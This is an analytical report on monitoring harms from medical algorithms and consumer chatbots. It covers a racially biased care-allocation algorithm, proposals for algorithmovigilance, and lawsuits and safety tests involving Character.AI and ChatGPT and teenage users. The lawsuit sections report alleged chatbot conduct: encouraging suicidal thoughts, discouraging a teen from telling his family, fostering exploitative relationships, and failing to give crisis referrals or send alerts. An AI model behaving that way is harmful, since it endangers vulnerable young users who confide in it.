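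The software was therefore fairly reliable for older children and poor for the youngest, who are also the hardest group to protect through side-effect reports on drugs. A radiologist who notices that the software is wrong about a baby will probably ignore its output and not report the error. Babic and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary example in which doctors stop looking at a triage tool they find useless, and nobody files a report.

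### A harm that patients could not see

Patients cannot report a harm if they don't know it happened. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as more attention from specially trained staff. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Doctors considered whether the rest of the top 45% should get the extra care.

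The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year as a stand-in for need, since sick people generally need more treatment. But Black patients received less care than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had left race out of the algorithm's inputs.

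The researchers compared the scores of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. To estimate how many people had missed out, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with the sickest Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

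A patient who was left out of the programme would have had no reason to complain, because no device had failed and nobody had told them that an algorithm was ranking people for extra care. Even a patient who knew their own score could not have discovered that healthier white patients had the same one. If that patient later went into hospital, the doctors would have blamed the illness. The FDA did not regulate the algorithm as a medical device, so nobody had a duty to report anything.

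An audit of the scores alone could have missed the problem too. Under the betting test of Chugg and colleagues, for example, a model is fair if its average prediction is the same for two groups. In this case, patients with the same score were not equally ill, so an auditor also needed to know how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues had each patient's score, race, costs, diagnoses and test results, but outsiders rarely get all of these for a commercial algorithm.

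Correcting the cause was easier than finding it. The researchers trained new versions of the algorithm on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the target was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The 27% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which chose patients with full knowledge of how ill they were, whereas a real algorithm has to predict how ill patients are.

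The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers worked with the company on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care later required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age as an input, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them. But a hospital that searched only for such inputs would have missed this algorithm, because it did not use race as an input.

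American hospitals have since corrected a similar harm for individual patients. A widely used formula for kidney function included an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed their placement on the transplant waiting list. In 2023 the national transplant network told hospitals to search old records and recalculate the results. By March 2024 more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for additional waiting time, two years on average, according to the Associated Press's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* (2024). The hospitals could recalculate the results because they had kept the test results used in the formula.

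### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 Peter Embi, a medical informatics researcher, proposed "algorithmovigilance", a counterpart of pharmacovigilance for algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) worked out which pharmacovigilance methods could be applied to algorithms in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*.

One approach is case reporting, in which anyone in contact with an AI system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would describe the patient, what happened, the software version, how the hospital had processed the data, and the events that led up to the error. Standard terms, like those of the drug dictionary MedDRA, would let analysts combine reports from different hospitals. These reports would supply much of the information missing from MAUDE, provided that busy staff filled in the longer form. However,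 case reporting would not have produced any reports about the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs.

Causality assessment may work better for AI than for drugs. Giving a patient a suspected drug again can be dangerous, but investigators can rerun software on the same data repeatedly. Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error first, then testing each part of the system, such as the scanner or the software that prepares the image, to find which one caused it. The hospital must have kept the data and the exact version of the model to do this. Errors from generative AI are harder to reproduce because it can give different answers to the same input.

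Rerunning the algorithm would not have helped Obermeyer and colleagues, however. It would have returned the same score each time, and the score predicted cost well. Investigators had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Continued evaluation after approval is the proposal closest to their audit. Balendran and colleagues want developers to test their systems on data from other hospitals and later years, look for racial bias and other blind spots, and publish periodic updates, as drug companies do. They also want each system's documentation to state how well the system works for particular subgroups, or that this is unknown. Such evaluations don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. But developers who judged the algorithm by how well it predicted cost would have passed it every time, so someone has to check the results against patients' actual health.

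Case reports are still useful for failures that nobody thought to measure, such as an alert sent to the wrong person. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its own problem-reporting network to AI errors in August (ECRI, 2026).

The FDA has been moving towards monitoring AI in use, mostly by asking for advice. In September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which included questions about monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the agency listed AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

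On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will publish its evaluations and put the results on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so the first results will take some time. The project could find errors that no doctor or patient has noticed. But to find errors concentrated in one subgroup, it will need each patient's traits and later diagnosis as well as the device's output. It will also need enough patients from each group, which for young children probably means recruiting children's hospitals.

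## Teenagers harmed by chatbots, and how the cases came to light

The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices do not cover general chatbots. If a teenager died after confiding in one, no company or doctor was required to tell a regulator that the chatbot might have contributed. The first cases became public because parents found their children's conversations and sued.

### Young users and studies of adults

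Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% had used one and 28% did so daily, according to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had also used a chatbot, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13.

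Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots vary much more. According to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The JED question covered much more than Pew's, which probably explains most of the gap. The estimates still leave a wide range for the number of teenagers exposed to any risk from such conversations.

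The best-known studies of chatbot users in 2025 covered adults. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI staff wrote with outside economists, classified more than a million conversations but left out users who had said they were under 18. It found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, a figure that may not hold for teenagers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested how chatbots affect loneliness and emotional dependence in 981 participants, all of them adults.

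This only loosely resembles the drug trials that left children out. Unlike a drug trial, the usage study came almost three years after the product's release and only described what people did with it, so it would not have detected a suicide even if it had included teenagers. Leaving minors out was also reasonable, because researchers would need a parent's consent to study a child's private conversations.

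In other respects, the gap is worse for chatbots, because a child can open one alone but can usually get an off-label drug only if a doctor prescribes it. However, a chatbot company stores the conversations of the young users its published studies left out, whereas drug companies lacked comparable data.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned what was in the conversations only after his death. She sued the company in October 2024, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

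Character.AI expressed sympathy, announced new safety features and argued in court that the US constitution's free speech protections covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Garcia had also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. Google said it had never designed or managed the product.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case without a trial, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reported that the defendants also settled four other families' suits. No court decided whether a chatbot had contributed to any of the deaths.

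Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found thousands of pages of conversations. They sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI*.

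OpenAI denied causing his death. In a court filing that November, the company said that he began having suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both sides' accounts of the transcripts can be accurate, since a chatbot may recommend a helpline in one message and respond dangerously in another.

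The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco court placed it with eleven other suits against OpenAI under a single judge, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. Many do not concern teenagers. In five of the early cases, the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

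One of the newest suits is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father also learned about his son's state of mind from transcripts. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

Unlike a medicine, a chatbot leaves a written record of what it did. But for a case to come to light, the teenager must not have deleted the record, and a relative has to think of looking for it and get into the phone. The family then needs a lawyer and must be willing to describe their child's death in public. Even the two best-known cases took nearly eight months and four and a half months to become public. Other families may never have looked, and a teenager who was harmed but survived may not want anyone to see the conversations.

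### From the families' suits to government action

Garcia's suit prompted several states to investigate Character.AI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Other evidence came from Reuters, which in August 2025 published internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage. The rules showed what could happen to a child but did not identify any child who had been harmed.

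On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers before release and monitor for it afterwards. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The orders could still produce information that a family's lawsuit would not, because a lawsuit is mainly about one child.

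Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes allegations that the company marketed its product as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. The state also alleges that chatbots calling themselves psychologists and doctors gave minors mental health advice. It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. No court is known to have ruled on its claims.

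In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued too, each in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. The complaints give examples in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, reinforced delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

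The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The company had introduced a version for teenagers in August, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

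Bernard and Hendrix note that the states coordinated these eight suits, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent findings. Treating each complaint as a separate report of harm would be the same mistake as counting several manufacturers' reports about the same child as separate cases.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. The attorneys general have objected that this restriction is voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse it.

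Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for sale. In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop it from selling users' private conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The records included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores for users the company had flagged.

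A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale at the end of the month.

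That condition protects the children's privacy, but it leaves open what will happen to their records. If the company deletes them, no investigator will be able to find out how often conversations like Setzer's occurred, or what became of the other teenagers who had them.

### Counting incidents from news reports

Without a reporting system, researchers have tried to count cases from press reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the OECD's press-based monitor for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

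The number of entries had grown almost tenfold, but most described lawsuits, repeated a case already in the database or discussed chatbots in general. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

Counting the people affected instead of the entries can make things worse. In another collection, the AI Incident Database, the researchers found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of instances of harm rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

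Lawsuits also affect when cases become public and draw attention to similar ones. The Raine suit received worldwide coverage in August 2025, and seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI that November. Journalists and parents then had a reason to check whether a chatbot was involved when a young person died. Similar stimulated reporting followed the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although the publicity about chatbots may have brought real harms to light.

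Use also grew. The researchers estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that 2.4 million of these conversations included a harmful or inadequate response in 2024, and 4 million did in 2025. On these figures, the share of conversations with such a response fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number rose by about two-thirds.

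The estimated fall is more believable than the estimated levels. The researchers based both on OpenAI's tests of its models in "challenging" conversations, which probably go wrong more often than ordinary ones, and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed similarly. They also treated users of all ages alike, and acknowledge that this could hide differences between groups. For example, the responses could have improved for adults but not for 14-year-olds.

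### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

Some teenagers who use chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, or 9.0 per 100,000. If users have the same rate as everyone else, the expected number of deaths among them each year is

1,952 × share of teenagers who use chatbots

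The surveys give these results:

| Teenagers who | Share | Expected suicides per year if chatbots have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI in their free time (2026) | 77% | 1,500 |
| Have ever used a chatbot (2025) | 64% | 1,250 |
| Use AI in their free time at least weekly (2026) | 47% | 920 |
| Use a chatbot daily (2025) | 28% | 550 |
| Have used one for emotional support or advice (2025) | 12% | 230 |

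These figures are rough because the surveys covered ages 13 to 17 and the deaths are from an earlier year. But they show that even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, three or four American teenagers who have used one would die by suicide on an average day. One or two of them would be daily users, whose phones would probably contain a chatbot conversation from the day they died or the day before.

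The number in the last row is probably too low, because teenagers who ask a chatbot for emotional support are likely to be more distressed than average. If their suicide rate is three times the average, the expected number rises from 230 to 700.

The lawsuits allege that the chatbot responded dangerously to a teenager who was suicidal, not just that the teenager used a chatbot and then died. To judge whether such responses raise the risk of suicide, an analyst would need to know how many teenagers received similar responses and did not die, but only the companies have records of those conversations.

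The small number of lawsuits does not show that the risk is small, either. Suppose chatbots raised the suicide rate of everyone who had ever used one by 10%. If 1,250 suicides a year were otherwise expected in this group, there would be 125 more. In the median study of drug reactions, 6% reached the official system. If families and lawyers brought the same share of the additional deaths to public attention, the public would hear of seven or eight a year.

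National statistics would not answer the question. Those 125 deaths would raise the total for this age group by about 6%. According to the CDC, suicides at ages 10 to 24 fell by 8.4% between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so rates can change by more than 6% for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Death certificates do not record chatbot use, so an analyst could not examine users separately, just as nobody could separate children with the codeine gene from the rest.

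### What could show that a chatbot caused harm

Transcripts are the most detailed evidence in any single case. They can show whether suicidal thoughts appeared before or after the first conversations, whether the chatbot argued against getting help, and whether the teenager acted on something it had said. But they leave out whatever was happening at home or at school. A blood test could detect a dangerous amount of morphine in a child who had taken codeine, but no test can show how much a conversation contributed to a suicide.

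Most cases of myocarditis linked to COVID-19 vaccines came within days of a dose, which was strong evidence that the vaccines caused them. A teenager who uses a chatbot every day has no comparable period without exposure. Analysts could check whether crises become more common after a user's conversations grow longer or after the company changes its model. The second comparison is better, because a teenager may talk to a chatbot more when their depression is getting worse, whereas a new model reaches all users regardless of their mood.

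Comparisons between chatbot users and non-users are hard to interpret because distress may lead people to use chatbots, the same problem that made antidepressants so hard to judge. In the JED Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the chatbots contributed or whether students who were already struggling turned to them. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both happen.

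Following the same students over time would help, because researchers could compare teenagers who were equally distressed at the start. Researchers could still miss a difference, such as a recent bereavement, that led some teenagers to use chatbots more and also worsened their distress.

Randomising a change to the product would avoid this. Companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, so a company could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its teenage users a few months before the rest. Withholding a safeguard that clearly works would be hard to justify, but companies often don't know whether a new one will work.

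Such a trial could not use suicide as its measure, because suicide is too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that cut the suicide rate by a fifth, from 9.0 to 7.2 per 100,000 a year, a company would need about 4 million teenagers in each group. The two groups together would equal more than half of the American teenagers who had used a chatbot in 2025. Suicidal thoughts are much more common. About 20% of high-school students told the CDC in 2023 that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. A trial that measured such thoughts would need only about 1,450 teenagers in each group to detect a reduction of a fifth. As with antidepressants, though, a change in suicidal thoughts would not show how much the number of deaths had changed.

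Character.AI's restriction on minors in November 2025 allows a weaker version of the same comparison. Researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost access to open-ended conversations, with 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept it. The comparison would underestimate any effect if many of the younger group gave a false age or moved to another chatbot. Researchers would also need records linking accounts to health outcomes.

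### Early evidence of harms and benefits

The OpenAI and MIT trial is among the strongest studies so far, although it provides no direct evidence about teenagers. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chat by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

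Participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This result is the most relevant to worries about teenagers, but it is also the least certain, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Chatbots may also prevent some harm, which lawsuits and incident databases would not record. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice,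 and 93% of those said it had helped. But people can find a conversation comforting even if it keeps them from seeking better help, and surveys cannot reach anyone who has died.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared four weeks of access to a chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Some of the difference may have come from receiving attention or expecting to get better, which a waiting list does not control for. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in if a participant was at risk. Teenagers using a general chatbot alone usually do not have that protection.

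## ChatGPT for Teens and what OpenAI can see of its young users

Drug regulators usually don't know how many children have taken a medicine, but OpenAI can keep a record of nearly every conversation a teenager has with ChatGPT. It could count how many young users mention suicide, check how ChatGPT responds, and see whether an update improves or worsens the responses. Since October 2025 the company has published a few such figures, but they either combine teenagers with adults or describe how teenagers use ChatGPT, and none measures how many teenagers come to harm.

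### How many users may be suicidal

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people, according to *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

The estimate combines all ages, so it is compatible with very different numbers of minors showing these signs. If a tenth of weekly users were under 18 and they were as likely as adults to show the signs, about 120,000 minors would have done so each week. If they were four times as likely, the number would have been about 370,000, and the overall figure would still be 0.15%.

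The 1.2 million are people who may be in danger, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. The weekly figures can't be added up over a year, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. Since nobody could read the conversations of 800 million people, software must have picked out the worrying ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users, 400,000 people, or a third of the 1.2 million, would have been counted by mistake.

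The same article reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help, such as a crisis line, 9% of the time, though this figure probably comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations.

A surveillance system that counted only messages, and not the people sending them, could also make a common use look rare. In OpenAI's study of adults, personal conversations made up 1.9% of messages, which its researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Yet 12% of teenagers in the Pew Research Center survey had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. The two figures would be compatible even if they described the same people. If 12% of users sent one in six of their messages about personal matters, those messages would make up 2% of the total.

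### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

Some teenagers give their real date of birth when they sign up. For the rest, OpenAI has used a machine learning model since January 2026 to predict whether a user is under 18. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the model bases its prediction on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what the conversations are about, and the age the user has stated.

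The age prediction became more important on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, filters and study tools within the ordinary app for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to place people in it automatically if they state that they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. A verified age can also trigger the switch, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

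The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested whether the prediction works. Fowler (2026), who works with the institute, reports the results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, the institute's staff used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts on starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved an account to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed on the adult version.

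OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that the model can take up to two weeks to make a prediction and is designed to use several signals, not just the age a user gives. Until then, the company said, users get some additional protection, though less than in the teen version. The one-week test shows that a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult can go at least a week without the full protections, and by OpenAI's account it could be two. It does not show what the model would have decided after two weeks.

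Caution about stated ages is reasonable, since adults may claim to be 13 as a joke or while writing a story. OpenAI's promise to act on a stated age evidently does not cover ages mentioned in conversation, although a parent could easily think it does.

### How errors in age hide a harm

Mistakes about age also distort the statistics. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. In a year, some harm affects 4 in every 1,000 minors and 1 in every 1,000 adults. The company's age model identifies 85% of the minors but labels 5% of the adults as minors.

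| | Labelled as minors | Labelled as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Actual minors | 85,000 | 15,000 |
| Actual adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| Minors harmed | 340 | 60 |
| Adults harmed | 45 | 855 |
| Measured rate of harm per 1,000 | 2.96 | 1.05 |

The company would conclude that minors are harmed 2.8 times as often as adults, when the true figure is four times. Most of the error comes from the 45,000 adults labelled as minors. Only 5% of adults are mislabelled, but there are so many adults that the mislabelled ones make up more than a third of the users labelled as minors.

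This problem gets worse as the subgroup gets smaller. If minors were 2% of users and the model made errors at the same rates, most of the people it labelled as minors would be adults, and the measured gap would shrink from fourfold to less than twofold. A company looking for harm to 13-year-olds alone would face the same difficulty.

An analyst who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. About 65% of those labelled as minors really are minors, as are 1.7% of those labelled as adults. If *m* is the true rate of harm among minors and *a* the rate among adults, then

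0.654*m* + 0.346*a* = 2.96

0.017*m* + 0.983*a* = 1.05

and solving the two equations gives back the true rates, 4 and 1 (apart from rounding). To learn the error rates, the company would have to check the real ages of a sample of users, including some who gave a false age.

The correction also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the minors the model misses are harmed as often as those it finds. A model that relies on mentions of homework and school timetables might miss a teenager who has stopped going to school and talks to ChatGPT at night. If the 15,000 missed minors were harmed at a rate of 10 per 1,000 and the others at about 3, the average would still be 4, but the measured gap would fall to twofold and the correction above would no longer recover the true gap. The missed teenagers would be in the most danger and would also lack the teen version's protections.

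### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

A low average can hide a group of very heavy users. Suppose 98.1% of teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 1.9% spend four hours. The average is about 14 minutes, and the heavy users account for nearly a third of all the time. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest adult users were also the loneliest, so these may be the teenagers an investigator most wants to know about. The 2% is hard to interpret without knowing what period it covers. If it refers to a single day, the share of teenagers who have such a session at some point in a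 year could be much higher.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of cases, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes of a break reminder. The reminders appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Many conversations would end soon after that anyway. If they had ten minutes left on average and ended at random times, 39% would end within five minutes without a reminder. To measure the reminders' effect, OpenAI would need to withhold them from some randomly chosen users and see how many of those users stopped.

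OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. This does not show that few of them confide in it, because the same teenager can ask about both algebra and self-harm in one week.

None of these usage figures measures harm. To judge the risk to teenagers, an outside researcher would need to know how many of them show signs of suicidal planning, how often ChatGPT responds badly to them, and how both numbers differ between, say, 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The researcher would also need the number of teenage users to convert percentages into counts. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky had asked OpenAI in August for several other numbers, including how many teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's and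 how often the system failed to send an alert, but the usage figures include neither of these.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's account can receive an alert if the teenager's conversations suggest a risk of self-harm. In July 2026 the company added alerts for accounts it had deactivated over violent threats, and in August it added alerts about eating disorders.

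These alerts could help OpenAI monitor harms as well as help families. A parent who receives one can find out whether the child is in danger, which OpenAI cannot do from the conversation alone. If the company asked parents what they found, it could estimate how many alerts were justified. But it would learn nothing about the crises its system missed, or about teenagers without a linked parent, who may have less support at home.

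To examine the missed crises, Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In other tests, they sent 450 prompts on these subjects and received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The testers continued these conversations but received no further alerts. Fowler counted four alerts in all the testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

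OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. It said linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. It also said it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The testers answered that some of their accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

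Three hours may not be long enough to settle the matter, since "several hours" could mean more than three. Fowler writes that some failures came well after the activation period, but does not give the times. If 13 accounts had finished linking, 13 failures would show with 95% confidence that the system sends alerts in no more than about 21% of such cases. If only five had finished, the alert rate could be as high as 45%. OpenAI knows when each account became active and could settle much of the disagreement by publishing the times, with the testers' permission. The testers could also repeat the experiment a day after linking the accounts.

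Even if OpenAI is right, parents have reason to worry. A mother who links the accounts because her son seems desperate one evening may assume she will be alerted to anything serious, but the alerts will not be working yet. OpenAI told the testers about this delay only after they had finished testing.

The pattern of alerts suggests that the system may wait for repeated signs of danger before it contacts a parent, which would reduce false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 5,000 of them are in crisis in a given week. A system that detects 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of the other teenagers would send 4,500 justified alerts and 9,950 false ones. False alarms could cause family conflict, lead parents to ignore the alerts, or stop teenagers from confiding in a chatbot that had urged them to get help. But a system that waits for weeks of evidence would miss a teenager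 who mentions suicide for the first time and acts soon afterwards.

### Whether the teen version improved ChatGPT's responses

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, so the two sets of results could be compared. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and Tech Times UK reports that 251 of the 450 did.

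For prompts that warranted one, the responses changed as follows:

| Response | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered necessary. The testers must have counted more than hotlines as referrals, since only 23% of the responses named a hotline. The institute also sets a 95% pass mark for five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. But ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before.

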